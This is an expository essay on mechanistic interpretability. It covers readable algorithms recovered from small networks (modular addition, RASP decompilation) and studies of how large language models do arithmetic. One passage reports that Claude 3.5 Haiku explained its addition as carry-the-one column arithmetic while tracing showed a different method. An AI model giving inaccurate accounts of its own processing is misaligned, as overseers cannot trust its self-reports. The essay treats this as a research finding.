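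As with the chess endgame table, the recipe explains why the play is good, since training favoured changes that helped the network win, but not why the network chooses one move over another in a given position. Olmo 3's code and seed don't explain its choice of words either, even to someone who has all the training data and can therefore reproduce the weights.

Finzi and colleagues show that a network can have a lot to learn from data produced by a short rule. They used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. Although the three rules have equally short descriptions, the results differed.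 One network quickly learned to predict rule 15. Another made no progress on rule 30, whose output it could not distinguish from random. A third kept improving on rule 54 with more computing power, and it stored a lot of information about the patterns that the rule produces.

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure the information in data by the programs that can describe it within a time limit. This excludes a recipe that takes thousands of hours to unpack, but it doesn't require that people can read the resulting program.

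An explanation must do more than shorten the data. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares Johannes Kepler, who condensed Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets into three laws, with an imaginary stenographer who copies the observations in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler's laws let someone work out where Venus will be on a later date. Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding consists in grasping how things depend on one another. Someone who grasps this can predict many of the facts and so doesn't need to store them separately, which is why understanding usually comes with compression.

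On this account, a good explanation of a network would help a person predict what it will do with a new input, or after someone changes one of its parts. The self-play recipe and the student's list of numbers are both short compared with the weights, but neither helps anyone make these predictions.

### Does an explanation have to be short?

Brevity is therefore not sufficient for an explanation, but it might still be necessary. Lillicrap and Kording say that anything they would call a meaningful understanding has so far required it. They allow that people or other intelligent beings may find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

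Queloz and Beckmann explain why people favour short accounts. Human memory is limited, and people need to work with ideas in their heads. They also need to show others that they understand something, for example to earn a patient's trust, and to teach it to students. A few clear principles are easier to demonstrate and teach than thousands of small adjustments. A system trained only to predict does not have these constraints, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for people to follow. If they are right, explanations are short because people need them to be, and a longer account could be just as correct.

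People also understand many things that have no short description. An encyclopedia cannot fit on one page without losing most of its contents, because facts about balloons don't follow from facts about bridges. Readers can still use it, because each article is fairly short and makes sense without most of the others. Large computer programs are similar if their authors have divided them well. An engineer can find out how an operating system saves a file without studying how it draws a window.

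The facts about balloons therefore show that a complete account of a network that stores many facts has to be long, but not that it has to be unreadable. If the network stored what it learned about different objects in separate parts, people could read it a little at a time, even if the whole were as long as an encyclopedia, provided that the part needed to answer any one question was short. A network in which every answer depends on millions of weights at once would be much harder to read, even if its weights compressed to a smaller file.

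Seiller's test compares only total lengths, so it could reject a long network that people can read in parts, and once repaired it would accept a game network that nobody can read at all. His proposal is more convincing as advice about the word "algorithm". It is reasonable to want a word for procedures like Euclid's method and mergesort, which are short enough to teach. The counting argument does not rule out that a trained network's weights implement such a method. Researchers have to examine particular networks to find out whether they do.

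## Networks from which a readable algorithm has been recovered

Researchers have found short, readable algorithms in some small networks trained on a single task. The best-known early case is a network that adds numbers modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network eventually answered nearly all the other pairs correctly, so it could not simply have memorised its answers. Although it has about 227,000 weights, its method can be written in a few lines.

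### Adding angles

The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It adds the two angles and picks the answer whose angle matches the total.

Suppose the clock has only seven hours, and the task is 3 + 5. The number 3 becomes 3/7 of a full turn and 5 becomes 5/7. Together they make 8/7 of a turn, which leaves the hand in the same place as 1/7 of a turn, so the answer is 1. To find it, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

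$$\sum_w \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where each w is a frequency, a multiple of 2π/7. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For c = 1, a + b − c is 7, so every cosine equals 1. No other answer achieves this:

| c | w = 2π/7 | w = 4π/7 | w = 6π/7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
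| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough to pick out the right answer here, but by a smaller margin, and with 113 hours the margin becomes tiny. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 of 2π/113. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the scores rules it out.

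The network never works with angles directly. Its table of token vectors holds the cosine and sine of wa for each number a. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these values according to a formula from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a matching formula for the sine. The last matrices use a similar formula to subtract the angle of each candidate answer, and they add up the cosines for the five frequencies.

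Nanda and colleagues called this method Fourier multiplication. It later became known as the Clock, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Other training settings can produce a different method called the Pizza. A person would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. That procedure is a shorter description of the function, but it isn't how the network computes it.

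### Evidence for the angles

Since other methods would give the same answers, Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of this one at each stage of the computation.

They first broke down the table of token vectors into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably strong, and later parts of the network used five of those. Next, they examined the combined matrix that turns MLP unit activity into scores. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55%. Of the 512 MLP units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

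They also replaced those 433 units with their formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the MLP layer's output, the network did worse than random guessing.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to related mathematical operations, calls the method "a completely understandable algorithm". That description fits the method, but the network does not implement the method perfectly. The other 79 MLP units fit the single-frequency formula less well, and the network improves when researchers delete part of its output, so it must contain something besides the method. The remainder hardly matters for this task, since the network gives the right answer almost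 every time.

Some of the remainder probably dates from earlier in training. The network learned its training pairs quickly but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved. Researchers call such a delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the network changed much more gradually on the inside. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it relied on the frequencies more and more, although its results on both training pairs and other pairs barely changed. The memorised answers faded and the results on other pairs improved only after that.

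The training included weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. The angle method solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched from memorising to the angle method. Describing a network that had memorised about 3,800 training answers would take about as many entries, so in this case the training that made the network generalise also made a short description possible.

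Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to read this one network, and they had to recognise mathematics specific to the task.

### Translating a transformer into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automated much of this work. RASP is a small programming language, introduced in 2021, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr compiles RASP programs into weights, whereas Huang and colleagues decompile transformers trained in the ordinary way into RASP programs.

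Their version of the language is called D-RASP. A program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position's number. It builds further variables with four operations:

- `select` compares each position with itself and every earlier one, and gives each pair a score.
- `aggregate` turns those scores into proportions and uses them to average a variable over the positions. Together, `select` and `aggregate` do the work of an attention head.
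- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The first of decompilation's two steps rewrites the whole transformer as a D-RASP program that gives exactly the same outputs. At the first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head multiplies two such sums together, which gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The network adds all four, so nobody can tell from the total which of them matters. The program gives each term its own `select` line, so a reader can see, for example, that a head compares only positions.

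The translation requires an assumption about layer normalisation, a part of the transformer that divides each vector by a measure of how spread out its entries are. (Nanda and colleagues left it out of their network.) The spread depends on the whole vector, so the token and position parts no longer contribute separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the spread without noticeably changing the model's outputs. They prove that the translation is exact if this assumption holds exactly. In practice it holds only approximately, and for some models it fails.

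### Sixteen million lines

The exact translation is usually far too long to read. Each attention head makes an averaged copy of every variable that reaches it, and the next layer's heads then compare every variable with every other. For a model with four heads in each layer, there are five times as many variables after the heads as before, counting the originals. Huang and colleagues also split each MLP layer into separate functions, one for each variable, which doubles the number again. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, and the number of comparisons roughly a hundredfold:

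| Layer | Variables coming in | Lines the layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |

The final scores need one more line for each variable, plus two lines to finish. A one-layer model therefore becomes a 56-line program, and a four-layer model becomes a program with 16,201,616 lines.

The second step shortens the program. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the transformer and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original model's. When a gate closes, a constant replaces the information that passed through it. They begin with large groups of connections and divide only the groups that survive, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

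They then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with named operations from a small library, such as "the same token" or "the previous position". They accept a replacement only if the program still behaves almost like the model. If nothing in the library fits an MLP function, they print examples of its inputs and outputs for a person to interpret.

Huang and colleagues trained both a one-layer and a four-layer model to find the most frequent letter in a string. The 56 lines and the 16,201,616 lines both shrank to the same three, given here in slightly simplified notation:

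```
a1 = aggregate(every position equally, token)
scores = project(a1, each letter to itself)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The first line computes each token's share of the string. For "banana", with a marker at each end, "a" has a share of 3/8, "n" 2/8 and "b" 1/8. The second line uses these shares as the letters' scores and ignores the markers. The third turns the scores into probabilities, and "a" gets the highest.

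The length of the exact translation is a poor measure of how complicated the method is, because almost all of the 16 million lines describe routes that information could take through the transformer but that make no difference to this task.

### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

Another model learned to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. Its program uses two attention steps:

```
s1 = select(positions where key = query - 1)
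a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(places where a1 = current token)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
scores = project(a2) + bonus for the end marker
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The first two lines record, at every position, the token just before it. For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the result is:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (the token before) | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

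Suppose the model has already written 14 and 23 after the separator. The current token is 23, so the program looks for the place where a1 is 23. That place is under the 6, so the program writes 6. The model then appends 6 to the text, and the same lines find 9. (A special rule finds the first number when the current token is the separator.) After the last number, nothing is left to copy, and the bonus makes the program write the end marker.

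The task allows no repeats because if 23 occurred twice, the program would find two matches and have no way to determine which number should come next. No line of the program refers to the length of the list, so it works for lists of any length that the model can take in. Researchers had already found this pair of steps, known as an induction head, in language models, and others had predicted that a transformer would copy lists this way. Huang and colleagues' procedure found it without being designed to look for it.

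The model that sorts lists repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it starts with 4, moves to 9, then 10, then 15, and stops when nothing larger remains. This program is only five lines long, but those lines don't contain everything, because the `select` line uses a table of more than 22,000 scores, one for every pair of numbers. Nothing in the library could replace that table, or the MLP function that picks out the largest share. A person can still understand the table from a picture of it, because the scores are highest where one number is slightly larger than the other and decrease from there.

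Most of the programs have such gaps. Across all the programs Huang and colleagues published, named operations replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP functions. The remaining operations are tables and functions that somebody has to interpret.

One of the neatest programs checks brackets nested up to four deep. At each point in a string, the model has to predict which symbols could come next. Its program computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. These shares alone don't determine how many brackets are still open, because one unclosed bracket makes up a smaller share of a longer string. But each string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share equals that of a single bracket and can serve as a unit. The program allows another opening bracket if the opening share exceeds the closing share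 by less than four of these units. It allows a closing bracket if the opening share is larger, and the end of the string if the two are equal.

### Models that handle longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. There were 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and counting, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule. For each task they kept the model that did best on the longer inputs, and for some tasks they kept others for comparison. Decompilation counted as successful if a shortened program gave the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs. The results for the best models were:

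| | Handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not handle longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The extra models for the algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. Some had the same number of layers as models that decompiled easily, so size was not the obstacle.

This fits an earlier conjecture that transformers learn to handle longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. The reason may be that a rule that doesn't refer to length, like the one in the copying program, takes fewer lines to describe and keeps working on longer lists, while separate tricks for particular lengths or positions take more lines and probably fail on longer lists.

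The link between handling longer inputs and being decompilable is strong but not perfect. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. For one copying task, all ten models handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. For a task that interleaves three votes and asks for the winner of each, two models could be decompiled even though none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

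Some of the successes are also less impressive than others, because three of the nine formal languages whose networks were decompiled can be handled without attention. In one, every string is a row of ones, and the program is a single line that always gives the same answer. In the other two, the current symbol alone determines which symbols can follow.

### How much a 90% match shows

The 90% threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a single disagreement at any scored position means the program fails to match the model on that input. If a model copies 50 numbers and disagreements occur independently, the program must agree on about 99.8% of individual numbers to match 90% of whole lists. But the program can still disagree with the model on one input in ten, and those may be the unusual inputs a reader most wants to understand. The tests also used random samples of up to 150 tokens, so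 they do not prove that a program matches its model on every input, even within that length.

The most readable version of a program can also be less accurate than the version that passed. For one model of the interleaved votes, the shortened program matched the model on 92% of inputs, but the figure fell to 80% after Huang and colleagues substituted named operations. This was unusual, as the final programs matched their models on 95% of inputs on average.

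A more basic worry is that shortening the program involves training. Huang and colleagues adjust the constants that replace deleted connections and refit the MLP functions they have split to make the program imitate the model. Part of the match might therefore come from this training rather than from the original weights. It is somewhat reassuring that the same method could not produce a short imitation of the models that did badly on longer inputs. Each remaining line also corresponds to particular parts of the transformer, so the program is much more closely tied to the weights than one written from scratch to give the same answers.

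The models are also very small, with one, two or four layers and at most 256 numbers to represent each token. Each model learned a single task with an exact rule. They record positions the way GPT-2 does, but most newer language models use other methods. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be turned into a simple RASP program, because its training data includes such varied grammar and world knowledge. They suggest that a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, but they did not test this.

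### What failed attempts show

Huang and colleagues regard most of their failures as findings about the models. A model that cannot handle longer inputs may depend on a collection of rules of thumb that work on some inputs, so there would be no short program to extract. They also accept that the method could miss a short program, for instance if the assumption about layer normalisation is false.

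Their results include good evidence that it sometimes does. Six of the models were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones, and Huang and colleagues could not decompile any of them. They then tried again, requiring the program to match the model only up to 50 tokens, and decompiled three of the six. Those three had a short description for the lengths they had learned, but the first attempt missed it because the program also had to reproduce the model's mistakes on longer inputs. The other three could not be decompiled on the second attempt either.

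For five of the formal languages, the models handled longer inputs but the procedure could not decompile them. One of these languages consists of brackets nested up to three deep. Models for depths two, four and twelve all yielded programs that count brackets, and changing the limit in the depth-four program to three would make it correct for this language. Either the depth-three model uses some other method or the procedure failed to find the counting. All five failures occurred because the procedure could not replace layer normalisation with a fixed number. This suggests that layer normalisation contributes to the models' computation in a way that D-RASP cannot express, though the contribution may still be simple.

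A short program that solves a task may not accurately describe a network trained to perform it. One line of code can correctly check whether a string contains an even number of ones, but it would be a poor description of Huang and colleagues' best model for that task. The model was right about 94% of the time on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and only about 63% of the time on the longest inputs.

How readable a network's algorithm appears can depend on the tools used to analyze it. Earlier analyses of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number found that they seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a less readable method than the Clock method for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this apparent complexity came from using a frequency analysis suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the method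 turns out to be the Clock applied to logarithms.

Here is how that works with seven as the modulus. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, if multiples of 7 are ignored:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is equivalent to adding exponents modulo 6, because each number is a power of 3 and the powers repeat every six steps. For example, modulo 7, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which is also 6 modulo 7.

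The networks were the same in both analyses. As with the 6502 chip, a short account existed, but the method of analysis obscured it. So when decompilation fails, the safest conclusion is that the network has no short program of the kind the procedure can find.

### Training that starts from a known algorithm

Researchers can also put a readable algorithm into a network before training and try to keep it there. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that classify photographs of textures.

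Zhang and colleagues distinguish two things people can mean when they say that a network follows an algorithm. The first is that the architecture has the same sequence of steps as a known algorithm, whatever the weights are. This is equally true of every network with that architecture, so it does not explain what any one of them has learned. Zhang and colleagues wanted the second kind of account, which depends on the network's particular weights.

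Their algorithm is the scattering transform, which mathematicians devised without training data. It slides small ripple-shaped patterns, called wavelets, across an image to measure how strongly the image varies at different scales and in different directions. It ignores the exact position of each ripple, applies more wavelets to the results, and averages over a large area. The averages describe the overall texture, so two photographs of the same kind of brickwork should have similar averages even if no brick is in the same place.

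Zhang and colleagues set a network's starting weights so that it carried out this transform exactly, added a simple layer to choose the category, and trained the whole network on photographs. In some runs they added a penalty that grew as the weights moved away from their starting values. They also proved that, under certain conditions, keeping the weights closer to those values lowers an upper limit on the gap between the network's errors on new images and on training images. The penalty could therefore improve accuracy as well as readability, especially when there are few training images.

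On DTD, a collection of everyday textures, the results with all the training data were:

| Network | Correct on new images |
|---|---|
| Scattering transform, left unchanged | 35.4% |
| Same architecture, random starting weights | 34.1% |
| Scattering start, no penalty | 43.3% |
| Scattering start, strongest penalty | 40.8% |

Starting from the algorithm helped. With a tenth of the data, the network that started from it without a penalty got 19.3% right, while the one that started from random weights got 11.1%. On the photographs in a different collection that looked least like textures, another kind of network did better once there was enough data.

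Zhang and colleagues compared each of the trained network's filters with the most similar wavelet to see whether the network was still readable. The filters remained much more like wavelets than those of the randomly initialized network, even when both had moved equally far from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, the wavelet-like filters hardly changed in scale or direction. Without it, they changed more on three of the four image collections, and the worst-matching filters became less like wavelets with more training data.

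The strongest penalty therefore lowered accuracy on DTD by about 2.5 percentage points and kept the network closer to the algorithm. Even that network was 5.4 points more accurate than the unchanged transform, and the original algorithm cannot explain this improvement because it came from what training changed. Training also let the network combine information from different colour channels, which the original transform handles separately. Because the filters are still wavelets, a reader can know what the individual steps measure, but not which changes made the network better at recognising textures.

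## What has been found inside large language models

Huang and colleagues doubted that anyone could turn a whole language model into a short program, but they thought a model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Arithmetic is a good task to check because there are several known short methods for adding, so researchers know which intermediate results to look for. They can also test a model on every pair of two-digit numbers. In most of the studies below, the model had to give its answer as a single token, in one forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

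### Thousands of simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and kept only those the models answered correctly.

Researchers located the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic by copying activity from runs on problems such as 21 + 17 into runs on problems such as 226 − 68. They then measured how much probability shifted from the second problem's answer, 158, to the first's, 38. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then raise the score of the right answer. A set of parts like this that accounts for most of a network's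 behaviour on one task is called a circuit.

To test the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of each part of the model outside it with that part's average activity over many arithmetic problems. The circuit's faithfulness, which measures how closely it matches the full model, averaged 0.96 over the four operations. A faithfulness of 1 would match the full model, and 0 is the result of replacing every part's activity with its average. The measure compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any token, so it can stay close to 1 when a wrong answer scores slightly higher, and 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of the answers right.

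The later MLP layers needed only about 200 of their neurons each, or roughly 1.5%. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that people can recognise. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158, but also the scores of 30 other numbers.

Several weak rules of this kind can still single out one answer. In the table below, the first rule is the one just described. The other three are invented, but Nikankin and colleagues found rules of the same types. Each rule adds one point to every answer it favours:

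| Rule favours | 148 | 157 | **158** | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Results from 120 to 160 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Even results | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Results ending in 8 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | **4** | 3 | 3 |

No other number gets four points. In the real model the rules have different strengths, and many more of them apply to each problem.

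Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics. They counted a neuron as following a rule if there was enough overlap between the problems that activated it most and the problems the rule covers. By that standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Switching off neurons confirmed that the rules matter. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy fell much more when the neurons switched off belonged to several of the rules that apply to a problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

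Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of memorised rules that falls between an algorithm and a list of memorised answers. They use "algorithm" to mean a single robust procedure that works for all numbers, like the column addition that children learn. The models instead combine many separate rules in no particular order, and they get some problems wrong. The rules also differ from a list of stored answers because each one covers many problems. (There are 501,501 possible additions with a total of at most 1,000.)

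The rules also developed differently from the angle method, which replaced memorised answers in the small network that adds modulo 113. In Pythia-6.9B, the final rules appeared gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these rules replaced an earlier method. However, the researchers could examine only the period after the model had become fairly good at arithmetic.

They acknowledge that their search was limited to types of rule that people had chosen. It is also unclear how a neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 before the model has worked out the result. The rules describe when neurons are active, but something must still combine the two numbers.

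### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that the models represent a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its angle on each of four circles. The angles complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. This representation extends a helix, the shape of a screw thread, which combines a line with one circle.

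A model can add 36 and 59 by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the position shared by all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95. The other circles help rule out 94 and 96, which are only 3.6 degrees from 95 on the period-100 circle.

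This is the Clock method from the small network, with different periods and a line added. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as follows for GPT-J, which has 28 layers:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the total.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

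The researchers tested the first step by replacing a number's activity with the nine-part formula for its helix. In the layer where this worked best, the formula raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity. They also fitted a formula to each of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons. These formulas gave roughly 75% of the performance of the neurons' real inputs.

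The third step is the least well understood. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that these layers produce the helix for the total, but could not isolate the calculation. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines, partly because the total's helix had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

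Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined the same three models in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* and warn that such a shape may represent a related quantity instead of the one it seems to represent. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle that seems to represent the last digit may represent the 21. For each quantity, they tested whether it could be read from the activity, whether it had a definite shape, whether the shape remained after they removed related quantities, and whether the model's output depended on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests, and 81% of the shapes seemed to come from related quantities.

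These results don't refute the helix. Kumar and colleagues set strict thresholds, and the shapes they found most clearly included a helix of varying width, which they regard as a refinement of the earlier account. Shapes that came from related quantities also affected the output about as often as the others. But the results show that finding a neat shape in a model's activity doesn't establish what the model uses it for.

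The method a model learns may also depend on how it divides numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained only on addition have to solve remainder problems when the answer takes several tokens, and they develop circular representations. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

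### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. It found two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the total is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

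The second path depends on what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Many people have also memorised that 6 + 9 is 15. In the usual written method, they then carry the 1 to the next column, but the researchers found no such step in the model.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace for the original answer shows a different method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that its method of adding developed separately during training. A model's account of its own method is therefore not a reliable substitute for reading its weights, even when the account describes a correct algorithm.

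The lookup-table feature also responds to sums that are not written out. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year, 1995, can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This reuse makes the feature look less like a memorised answer to one type of question and more like a subroutine, a piece of code that a program can call from many places.

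Some of their other traces also show separate steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represents Texas and then Austin. Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California changes the answer to Sacramento. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributes to the original answer, so the model can use a shortcut and a two-step method at the same time.

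### How much the traces cover

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how parts of a model contribute to one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make them. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what each one represents. The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

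The resulting "replacement model" is an imperfect copy. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right without being very confident. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% for its own best replacement.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction for each remaining error, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. Nobody can interpret the corrections, and two models can produce the same outputs by different methods. The researchers therefore check a graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

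Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Removing the less important parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers then group related nodes by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates the descriptions, and the models it was tested on include the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

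The original graphs also take the attention pattern as given, so they can show that information moved from an earlier word to a later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier word. A later article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, adds attention to the graphs but lists many open questions about it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that these graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter reflects the researchers' judgement about prompts they chose, so it does not mean that people can read a quarter of the model.

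A graph of how a model computes 36 + 59 doesn't necessarily explain how it computes 47 + 18. To explain the model more generally, researchers need the connections between features that hold for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues were able to use these connections to understand how the model adds small numbers, but they often found them hard to interpret elsewhere because unrelated connections interfere with one another.

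### One set of neurons for sums, months and hours

The Llama models provide the best evidence that the rules and the rotations belong to the same method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle and could move six places around it instead.

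Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activity between questions. When they inserted the relevant activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved activity from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the transferred activity produced the right total in 63% of attempts, so the mistake often came from converting the total into a month.

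Most of the addition takes place in one MLP layer, where 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the work. Without them, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept those 28 and removed all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was still 86%. (The rest of the model remained in place both times.)

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes where the total lies on the circle with that period. For four hours after 18:00, the total is 22. The period-2 group identifies it as even, and the period-5, period-10 and period-20 groups each compute a remainder of 2. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points to the correct position. After the researchers removed the two neurons in the period-2 group, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the correct answer.

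A neuron that responds to even results would count as a heuristic under Nikankin and colleagues' scheme. In Feucht and colleagues' account, such a neuron is also part of a calculation that follows the same plan for every period. Someone could describe that plan in a few sentences without listing each neuron.

This account covers only questions that involve addition in one model, and it does not explain how the model converts 14 into February. The 28 neurons alone also did worse when both numbers were large, probably because the selection missed some neurons with longer periods.

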